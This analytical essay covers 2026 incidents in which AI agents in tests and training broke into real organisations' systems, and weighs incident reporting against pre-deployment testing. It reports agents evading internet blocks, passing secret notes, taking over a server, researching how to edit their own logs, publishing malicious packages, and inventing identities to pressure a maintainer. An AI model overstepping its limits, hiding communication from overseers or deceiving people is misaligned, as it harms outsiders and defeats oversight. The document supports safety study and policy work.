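OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

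The three models involved behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the invented target. It took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
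- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Its reasoning noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

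Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that connects a model to its test. That reasonably describes how the models got online, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model carried on after recognising a real company. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four arose in tests built by the same partner.

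Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. We can infer little about ordinary use from that rate, because the models in these tests were instructed to break into something and lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have.

### The AI Security Institute's own tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, a few days after OpenAI's announcement, while running a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. The developers' filters were switched off and internet access was deliberately left on. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations in ten of the runs between July 25 and 28.

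In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it warns that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being alert.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The nine Mythos 5 runs are weaker evidence than they look because they were not independent. One agent had left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so there seemed to be no permitted way to solve it. But agents misbehaved in some runs even when they had the instructions they needed.

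### Forms sent to real authorities

In October Anthropic disclosed some less serious cases. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports a total of 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. One was submitted in May and 19 in August. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them all to 2026, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August applications to 2025.

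In another test, on July 18, a model made up a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police. The police website's spam filter caught it before any detective saw it. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content to complete its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it.

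The table compares these incidents with the February case in which an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who had rejected its code. It also includes the first signs of trouble in OpenAI's training runs. The delay is the time from the earliest event to the first public account.

| Incident | Where it arose | Harm to outsiders | Who found it first | Delay | Closest earlier warning |
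|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article attacking Shambaugh, February | Use | Damage to his reputation | The victim | None | Anthropic's blackmail study |
| OpenAI agents' first secret messages, May | Training | One agent used a stranger's exposed login | An OpenAI team | About 12 weeks | Known cheating on tests |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Testing | Loss of private code, credentials and some data | Hugging Face | 5 days | Hacking tests, and OpenAI's own alerts |
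| Claude and three organisations, from April | Testing | Loss of data and credentials, malicious code on 15 systems | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months | Hacking tests, for the ability only |
| AISI's test runs, July | Testing | Limited effects, no harm established | AISI | 10 days | The Hugging Face disclosures |
| False murder tip, July | Testing | Police time | Anthropic | About 12 weeks | Tests for fabricated facts |
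| Visa forms, from May | Testing | 20 false applications, none processed | Anthropic | About 5 months | None this specific |

### When the test is the danger

Six of the seven incidents in the table happened before release or outside any release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had argued in January 2025 that this could happen. The argument is that testing before sale makes sense for products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. But a powerful AI model can harm strangers before its release if thieves steal it, employees misuse it, or it pursues a goal that nobody intended, even during training. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these.

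METR still thought pre-deployment testing was probably necessary. It also wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test the model before employees used it widely. It called for better security and monitoring inside companies, public disclosure of dangerous abilities, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

The Hugging Face case fits this argument closely. The main model was a research prototype with no release date, so a rule requiring a test before release would not have applied to it. Hassabis's proposed review before release would not have covered it for the same reason.

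METR's essay did not address the risk that the test itself could cause the harm. In a hacking test, a model tries to attack a target, usually with its safeguards off and often with an internet connection to make the exercise realistic. If the test's containment fails, outsiders face a more dangerous version of the model than any customer would get. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

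Anthropic has now cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works. This protects outsiders, but models that customers use on the live internet will now be tested without it, so the tests may predict their behaviour less well. The missing access also gives an agent one more clue that it is in a test.

These incidents are weaker evidence about released products. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, and OpenAI believes its production monitoring would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Neither company has published a trial that would let outsiders confirm either claim. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, though few people were looking for it.

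### The alarms inside OpenAI

Capability tests had given fair warning. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) cited an AISI evaluation in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol carried out long, complicated attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI wrote that the break-in implied that these "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

There was also some evidence about whether models would break into networks uninvited, not just whether they could. OpenAI says researchers have seen AI systems cheat for at least a decade, citing a program that learned to circle a boat-racing course collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol had also tried to get around restrictions more often than the previous model. But a developer could have read all of this and still not expected hundreds of agents to form a group and divide up the work.

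OpenAI's employees had much more specific warning from watching its agents in training and testing. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent in training has a task that needs a web page it can't reach. It tries to get round the block and fails. |
| May 12–13 | Agents start leaving one another notes on the software server. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time an OpenAI team notices the notes and some of the forbidden access. |
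| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run and its message board. They advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the server. Staff discover that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests after making repairs. |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board. |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |

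More than six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI had seen agents talking in secret and reaching the internet. The company says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, and that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly calls this a failure to act on several warnings.

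This list looks more damning in hindsight than it was at the time, because an AI company's security staff see many alerts and the table leaves out those that led nowhere. OpenAI also found later that complex cheating and secret communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It measured this with monitoring software that it had improved with the incident in mind, so its staff could not have seen the same results in June.

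Still, staff did not need better software to act on the June 27 alert. They had correctly identified the message board and the test it came from, but they advised letting the run continue. This is equivalent to flagging a model and then releasing it without fixing it.

The incidents are also relevant to the complaint that the blackmail study left its models no acceptable way out. ExploitGym's designers and AISI accidentally did something similar when they gave agents tasks with no permitted solution, or none that the agents could see. Many of those agents broke rules to get a result. David Sacks could still fairly say that nobody had seen an AI blackmail anyone outside a test, but these cases show that agents can be given an impossible task even when nobody is trying to provoke bad behaviour.

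### Did one disclosure prevent the next incident?

Hugging Face published the first account of the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21. Anthropic started its review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed since April.

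AISI's case is less encouraging. Its agents' misconduct began on July 25, four days after a public statement that agents in a hacking test had attacked an outside company. AISI was still running a hacking test with open internet access and no live monitoring. Its general security system detected the misconduct on July 28, and staff shut everything down within an hour.

The visa forms may show the same thing. If the August batch dates from 2026, Claude filed 19 of the 20 forms after Anthropic had announced its own break-ins. By October the company had cut internet access for hacking tests and some other high-risk tests, but not yet for the rest. A form-filling test probably did not look dangerous. The July disclosures led developers to look for the failure that had just occurred, but developers took longer to find milder versions of it.

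### Warnings that nothing has borne out

It is easy to start from an incident and find an earlier paper that resembles it. Researchers have published a great many warnings about AI, so some will match whatever happens. Suppose there are 40 distinct warnings, and each has a 5% chance of resembling a given incident by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

A fairer method is to start with the warnings and check what followed each one. The table does this for nine warnings. They were not chosen at random, and splitting or merging rows would change the score.

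| Warning | Made by | Position by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models may harm outsiders before release by pursuing unintended goals | METR, 2025 | Happened at Hugging Face |
| Agents may win people over by persuasion or coercion | METR, 2025 | An agent tried in AISI's tests and failed |
| Agents may copy themselves out of the developer's computers | METR, 2025 | Not reported in any of these incidents |
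| Thieves may steal an unreleased model | METR, 2025 | Not part of any of these incidents |
| Employees may misuse an unreleased model | METR, 2025 | Not part of any of these incidents |
| Agents may use a secret to blackmail someone | Anthropic, 2025 | No known case |
| Agents may let a person die to avoid replacement | Anthropic, 2025 | No known case |
| Models may soon help novices make known biological threats | OpenAI, 2025 | No confirmed case known |
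| GPT-6 Astra may attack software suppliers without being asked | AISI, September 2026 | Seen only in simulation |

One of the nine warnings has come true and another came close. The other seven are not necessarily false alarms, because some concern events that are supposed to be very rare, and some may have led people to prevent what they predicted. But a critic can reasonably object that a warning cannot be proved wrong if it sets no deadline.

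METR's essay was more specific than most because it named training and internal use as the places where harm might occur. It gave no probability or date, so nobody can score it the way Williams and colleagues scored OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4.

AISI's warning about Astra comes closest to a checkable forecast. The Next Web reported that Astra, with its filters off, completed an unrequested attack on simulated suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If outside researchers later find no difference between the two models in real agent work, the test's ranking will have been wrong.

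### The model OpenAI held back

At the end of September, internal tests led OpenAI to drop its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during the tests.

This is the strongest example here of testing working as its supporters want, because the developer found a flaw and kept the model from the public. But it can't show that the test was accurate, because without a public release nobody will find out how often GPT-6.1 Astra would have overstepped when customers used it. Withholding the model may have prevented the harm the test predicted, or the prediction may have been a false alarm.

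The test probably wasn't the only reason OpenAI stopped the release either. In June, its staff had seen agents act far outside their scope and let the run continue. Three months later, the same kind of behaviour was enough to stop a release. A break-in, a public investigation and much criticism had occurred between the two decisions, and the reports had given OpenAI a reason to take its test results more seriously.

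The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models because of the incident disclosures. The company said that its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low" and that the change reflected uncertainty.

Deciding not to release a model also does not address METR's concern, because the company can keep using and testing it. OpenAI had never planned to sell the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

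### Why the public found out

The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in because Hugging Face was good at security. It detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

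Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had detected the intrusion. If Anthropic had not searched its records and disclosed what it found, there would probably be no public record of those two cases.

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection if Hugging Face had not reported it. Most of what the public knows about these events therefore came from one competent victim's report and the two companies' disclosures that followed.

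### What the law required

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, requires reporting of "critical safety incidents", which it defines mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that state officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below this threshold. The attack, by about 700 agents on another company, therefore did not trigger the law, even though OpenAI has its headquarters in the state.

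The European Union also has a reporting duty, and OpenAI did notify the authorities there. But the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another. New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to California's law, doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

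After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and prevent repeats. The force, a group of officials that includes the Director of National Intelligence, called this process "not optional" but named no penalty for ignoring it, as PJ Media points out. Within days it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process.

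The next day, three federal agencies published more precise voluntary guidance. As Hoefer describes it, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and so undermines the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. An event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident is a "control near miss". Attacks in which an outsider manipulates the model belong in a different category.

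Under these definitions, OpenAI would have had something to report by May 26, when its agents got around a block on internet access, even if no one outside the company had been harmed. But the guidance is voluntary, and it was published five months after that date.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its proposals in September, before the White House acted. It wants lawmakers to:

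1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to whoever runs it;
5. specify what data developers must keep;
6. try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly;
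7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

Near misses and internal use matter most for prediction. All but one of the incidents in the first table arose in training or testing, so a law that covered only released products would not have applied to them. Near misses are more common than disasters and may show a recurring weakness while there is still time to fix it. During AISI's tests, malicious code nearly got into public software, and the most useful facts about the case would be the same if the maintainer had been fooled.

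The proposals on evidence address practical problems. Anthropic could review its tests back to April only because it had kept the transcripts. At OpenAI, METR had to deal with agents that had researched how to edit or delete their own records. An investigator who relies on logs that an agent can change may reach the wrong conclusion about what the agent did.

### The case against wider duties

Wider reporting duties could produce more reports than anyone can use. In a hypothetical year, developers file 10,000 near-miss reports, 20 of which describe problems that will lead to serious harm. If a regulator's screening caught 80% of those 20 and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, only 16 of the 515 flagged reports, or about 3%, would be real warnings. OpenAI's own staff, who understood the systems well, looked at a real warning in June and let it pass. An official reading their summary of it might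 have done no better.

Candid reports also expose companies to legal risk. Hoefer points out that a good report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is the evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. If honesty increases a company's liability, its lawyers will advise it to write less or investigate less. GovAI's safe harbor is meant to counter this, but overly generous protection could shield a company that had been careless.

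Outside investigation can discourage openness too. METR admits it knew a harsh report might lead developers to keep outsiders away next time, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and it allowed METR to publish only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. Compulsory investigations would reduce the need for such bargaining because companies could not keep investigators out. But they would also cost more and could expose trade secrets or details that help attackers.

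A narrower duty might meet some of these objections. A law could require confidential reports when an agent gets past a control meant to contain it, but not when it only cheats within the test, for example by looking up an answer. That would have covered the events of May 26 and the June 27 alert.

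## What study would show which practice predicts harm better?

Nobody appears to have used pre-deployment tests and incident reports to forecast the same AI harms and then checked which forecasts were more accurate. The break-ins of 2026 are a poor substitute for such a study, because anyone looking back already knows which warnings mattered. Medicine, road safety and aviation have long combined checks before use with reports afterwards, and their experience is a guide to what a fair comparison would need.

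### Medicines

A company must test a new drug in clinical trials before the FDA approves it. After approval, doctors and patients can report side effects. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 (32%) had a new safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a boxed warning on the label or a public safety notice. The first such action came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

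Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, so this doesn't mean that the trials failed for a third of them. Drugs that looked too dangerous in trials never reached the market, so the study couldn't count the harm that the trials had prevented. A study of released AI models would have the same limitation, because it would leave out models like GPT-6.1 Astra that testing had kept from the public.

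Drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on less direct evidence of benefit, had 2.2 times the rate of later safety events, which fits the idea that less thorough testing leaves more problems to find afterwards. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of other drugs, which suggests that more scrutiny doesn't always mean fewer later problems. Perhaps the quick reviews went to drugs whose trials had raised few concerns.

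Some evidence suggests that a regulator's doubts at approval help predict safety problems. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, studied 560 drugs approved from 2001 through 2019. Among the 260 most recent, those for which the FDA had ordered a follow-up study at approval reached their first safety action in about a third of the time the others took. The FDA may have correctly foreseen problems, or the extra studies may have found problems that would have gone unnoticed in other drugs. An AI study would face the same ambiguity if its auditors looked hardest where testers had already raised concerns.

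The result also depends on what counts as a safety problem. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had a later safety action. Most of these actions were new warnings or precautions on the label, which Downing and colleagues counted only if they were boxed. By that narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would count. Researchers who chose the definition after seeing the results could change the share threefold, making the trials look better or worse.

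Most side effects of drugs in use go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share unreported was 94%, and 85% for specific serious reactions.

A forecaster couldn't reliably correct for this by multiplying every count by about 17 (6% is roughly one in 17), because reporting rates vary widely between reactions. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug‐induced' disorders*, compared British reports of 20 types of reaction with hospital records. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital episodes. Multiplying by 17 would leave a reaction that nobody reported at zero, and would greatly exaggerate one that doctors report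 nearly every time. The figures above 100% also suggest that the hospital records were incomplete or classified some cases differently.

### Cars

The worst outcome with driverless cars is hard to test for because it is rare. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

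Measuring the death rate, as opposed to putting a ceiling on it, takes much longer. To estimate a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, researchers need to observe about 96 events:

(1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96

At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years, before 96 deaths occurred. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough to sell. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on that measure.

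RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the dilemma this creates. Cars that go on sale before they are very safe might improve faster and save more lives overall, but a bad crash could provoke a backlash that stops the industry.

Ten years later, the companies still haven't driven far enough to settle how their cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. Human drivers would average about 1.9 deaths over that distance, with roughly a 16% chance of none, so a record of no deaths would have been encouraging but not conclusive.

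Compulsory crash reports have made it possible to measure more common harms. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, examined reports from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates and events that were not really crashes left 736 crashes with the automation engaged. The researchers judged that drivers would normally have reported only 22% of these to the police. Counting only crashes of that kind, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people driving in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

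A raw count of the reports would have misled because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers also couldn't calculate a rate for any company except Waymo, because the others don't publish their driverless mileage. IIHS has asked the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to make them publish it.

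NHTSA meant the reports to help it find defects, not to provide rates. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) calls the reporting order an "early-warning mechanism" and says that reports about driver-assistance systems have informed numerous investigations. NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses because they would add to companies' work. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that a manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them.

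### Aviation

Pilots and other aviation workers in the United States can voluntarily report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A single detailed report can reveal a hazard, such as two taxiway signs that are easy to confuse. But Kumar and colleagues note that, according to NASA, the reports cannot be used to estimate how often such problems happen in total or to show a stable trend.

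If such reports double in a year, pilots may be making twice as many mistakes or reporting twice the share of them. Researchers can't tell which from flight counts, because they don't know what share of mistakes pilots report.

Driverless cars have the opposite problem, because companies must report their crashes but most don't publish their mileage. For AI, outsiders usually don't know what share of failures is reported or how often the systems are used, so a study would have to find out what happened without relying on reports.

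### A forecasting contest

The nearest template is Chan's proposal for scoring evaluators on how well they predict unseen test results. A study of real risk would replace those test results with outcomes from real use. It might run as follows:

1. The organisers choose several new models from different developers, a list of perhaps 20 harms and a period of three months after release. They define each harm in writing and fix the scoring rule.
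2. They assign forecasters to teams at random, so that one team doesn't win because it happened to attract the better forecasters. All teams have the same amount of time and the same basic facts about each model and its expected users.
3. Each team forecasts the rate of every harm, with a range to show how unsure it is, and lodges the forecasts with a public registry before release.
4. Independent auditors take random samples of real use and count the harms without seeing the forecasts.
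5. A judge scores the teams.

The teams would differ only in their evidence.

| Team | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tests | Full results of the pre-deployment tests, including the number of trials |
| Reports | Incident reports about earlier models and similar products |
| Both | Everything the first two teams see |
| Control | Only the basic facts |

The control team follows Chan's suggestion to compare evaluators with people who know little more than a model's size and the computing power used to train it. The organisers should also score a forecast that assumes no change from the previous model, since OpenAI's deployment simulation did no better than that on average. If neither the test team nor the report team could beat these two benchmarks, their ranking against each other would matter little.

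Chan also suggests that forecasters may hardly differ in accuracy, because nobody can predict a model's behaviour well. A small trial with two or three models would test this before anyone paid for the full study.

The study could not fully separate test evidence from incident evidence, because incidents shape tests. Weidinger and colleagues describe how reports in an FDA incident database showed that some medical devices failed more often for patients of certain races, which influenced later guidance on who should take part in trials. OpenAI also added a sycophancy test after GPT-4o flattered its users. The study would therefore measure how useful today's tests are, but it could not show how useful they would be if their designers had no reported failures to learn from.

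Deployment simulation is hard to assign to a team because it is a test run before release, but it replays conversations from real use. The fairest choice is probably to give it to the test team and ask for two sets of forecasts, one made before the team sees the simulation and one after.

The report team is also at a disadvantage because a model has no incidents of its own before release. A second round of forecasts four weeks later, covering the rest of the period, would let that team use early reports about the model itself. If its forecasts then became more accurate than the test team's, the result would favour reporting as a predictor, but the evidence would have come from four weeks of harm to users.

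### Counting the outcomes

The auditors would need large samples. If a harm occurs in 30 of every 100,000 conversations, they would need about 320,000 conversations to find 96 cases. Kalra and Paddock used the same calculation for road deaths. For a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, the auditors would need 96 million.

People can't read 320,000 conversations, so a language model would have to screen them first. The auditors could then check everything it flagged. Failures it missed are a bigger problem. If people read 10,000 of the conversations it had passed and found no failures, the failure rate among the rest could still be as high as 30 per 100,000 by the rule of three, which is as high as the rate they are trying to measure. It would be more efficient to check mostly conversations the screener had nearly flagged, plus a smaller random sample of the others, and then correct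 for the uneven sampling. The screener should also come from a different developer than the model under study.

A bad reply doesn't always lead to harm, so for some categories the auditors could ask a random sample of users what happened next, much as drug safety researchers look for unreported reactions. They could also check how many of the failures in their sample had reached a public database. This would directly estimate the reporting rate, which can't be estimated from incident databases alone. For agents, they would have to sample whole tasks and the records of the agent's actions, because a harmless final message may follow a harmful action.

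The study would need access to private conversations, which developers would have to grant or a law would have to require. The auditors would need to work under strict privacy rules. If only developers with good safety records volunteered, the results might not apply to the others.

### One category, scored

Suppose one harm on the list is a chatbot giving a dangerous dose of a medicine. The test team forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 conversations, the report team forecasts 120, and the auditors find 30.

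| | Cases per 100,000 | Error as a factor | Cases a day in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test team's forecast** | 10 | 3 times too low | 1,000 |
| **Report team's forecast** | 120 | 4 times too high | 12,000 |
| **Auditors' count** | 30 | | 3,000 |

The test team is closer, by a factor of 3 against a factor of 4. The usual way to score errors of this kind is to take logarithms, which treats a forecast that is three times too low as being just as bad as one that is three times too high:

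Test team: ln(30 / 10) ≈ 1.10

Report team: ln(120 / 30) ≈ 1.39

But the test team made the more dangerous error, since a developer who believed its forecast would expect 1,000 cases a day and get 3,000. If the organisers counted underestimates double, the test team's penalty would rise to 2.20 and the report team would win. Both rules are defensible, so the organisers must choose one before they see any forecasts. Chan suggests discouraging exaggeration under the second rule by also judging teams' reasons and looking for repeated overestimates across exercises.

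Even a sample of 320,000 conversations is also too small to show which team won this category. With 96 observed cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 36 per 100,000. The two teams would tie at a true rate of √(10 × 120), or about 34.6, and above that the report team would be closer.

The team with both kinds of evidence might predict harm better than a team with only one. If it forecast the tie point of 34.6, it would be off by only about 15%, because one source's estimate is too low and the other's is too high. Combining tests and reports won't help with a harm that both miss, for instance because nobody has thought of it.

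A study would need many categories of harm to give a reliable answer. If the test team's forecasts were closer in 15 out of 20 categories, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But if that team were the better forecaster in 70% of all categories, a study of 20 would produce such a clear result only about 42% of the time. A study of 50 would do so about 78% of the time. These figures assume that the categories are independent, but one fault in a model can increase several kinds of failure at once, so adding models and developers would be better than dividing the harms more finely.

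### Scoring surprises separately

A team could forecast every listed rate well and still miss the failure that mattered most, because the organisers hadn't listed it. So each team should also describe up to ten new kinds of failure it expects. Without a limit, a team could name 200 and would be right about some of them by luck.

After the three months, auditors who hadn't seen these lists would search the samples for failures outside the fixed categories. Other judges, who didn't know which team had written which prediction, would decide which predictions matched the failures found. A vague entry such as "the model may mislead users" should get no credit. The score would count both the new failures a team had predicted and its predictions that matched no failure.

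The report team may have an advantage here, but its reports describe failures of earlier models. If a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't, a test of that ability may be the only available warning.

### Warnings that remove their own evidence

The main obstacle to such a study is that a forecast can prompt a repair that makes the forecast wrong. Suppose testers predict that a new model will misstate medicine doses in 250 of every 100,000 conversations. The developer fixes the model, and after release auditors find only 25 cases per 100,000. The forecast was ten times too high, although it may have been accurate for the model the testers examined. If the developer had ignored the warning, the testers would have scored well, but more users would have received dangerous advice.

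Medical researchers have analysed a closely related problem, in which hospitals use statistical models to predict which patients will do badly and doctors treat patients differently because of the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) argues that worse accuracy after a model comes into use is sometimes desirable. It also proves, for a simple kind of treatment rule, that if a model's predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model has been useless for their decisions. For example, if a model predicts that 30% of a group will have heart attacks, and 30% still do after doctors have acted on the prediction, the doctors' actions made no difference.

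This obstacle affects reports as well as tests. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of the first complaints, so anyone who had used those complaints to forecast a month of flattery would have been wrong. But warnings from tests come earlier and leave more time for repairs, so simply scoring forecasts against outcomes would probably penalise the test team more.

A warning can also cause the opposite error by helping to bring about what it predicts. If researchers publish a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, attackers may copy it, and the forecast of misuse will then look more accurate than it would have otherwise. The organisers could reduce this risk by sealing the forecasts until the study ended, except where the developer needed to know about a serious danger.

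Recording each forecast before the developer makes any repairs would help. The record should identify the exact model version, and the team should make a second forecast for the repaired version. Otherwise, a team whose warning did not come true could claim that someone must have fixed the problem.

The organisers could then estimate what the unrepaired model would have done, by replaying real conversations with both versions. Suppose the unrepaired model fails in 180 of every 100,000 simulated conversations and the repaired one in 20, while the repaired model's rate in real use is 25. The simulation was slightly too low for the repaired model. If it was too low by the same factor for the unrepaired one, that model's rate in real use would have been

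180 × (25 / 20) = 225 per 100,000

The testers' forecast of 250 was then only about 11% too high, and the repair prevented roughly 200 failures in every 100,000 conversations. The method's weakest assumption is that the simulation errs equally for both versions. OpenAI's simulation was much less accurate for some kinds of misbehaviour than for others, so the organisers should treat 225 as a rough estimate. The method would also be harder to use for agents.

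For minor faults, a developer could get stronger evidence by releasing the fix to a random half of users a week before the rest. Delaying the fix this way would be indefensible if the fault could kill someone.

### Comparing places with different rules

A third approach is to compare places that adopt a rule at different times. Doernberg and colleagues made a simpler before-and-after comparison for a 2007 American law that strengthened the monitoring of drugs after approval. They found that 20.7% of drugs approved before the law took effect had a safety action within five years, compared with 14.4% of those approved afterwards. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.47 to 1.02.

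Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. Fewer safety actions could mean that the newer drugs were safer or that the FDA was finding fewer of their problems. Among drugs with an action in the first five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, which could reflect faster detection. No comparable group of new drugs was outside the law, so other changes over those years could also have affected the result.

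A comparison group would help with that last problem. Suppose one country makes AI testing compulsory and its rate of some harm falls from 40 per 100,000 conversations to 20, while the rate in a similar country without the rule falls from 40 to 30. If the two rates would otherwise have followed the same path, the rule accounts for a fall of 10 per 100,000, half of the first country's total.

Such a comparison may be impossible for the largest AI models because people in different places use the same ones. If California's law makes a developer repair its model, New Yorkers get the repair too. The comparison would work better for rules about local uses of AI, such as a requirement that hospitals test a chatbot on their own patients' questions before adopting it. The researchers would also have to measure harm by sampling rather than by counting reports, because a new duty to report incidents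 will raise the number of reports even if it makes people safer.

### What nobody can score

Even a very good version of this study could not show which team is right about catastrophes. Suppose the test team puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and the report team puts it at 0.1%. Each year without one would multiply the odds that the report team is right by 0.999 / 0.99, an increase of less than 1%. It would take about 250 such years to favour that team by ten to one. A single catastrophe would favour the test team by the same amount.

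The organisers could score forecasts of lesser events that might precede a catastrophe, such as an agent escaping from its test environment. This would be useful in itself, but skill at forecasting escapes may not carry over to forecasting disasters. Apollo Research's experience with early-warning tests for scheming gives some reason to doubt that it would.

### Reading the result

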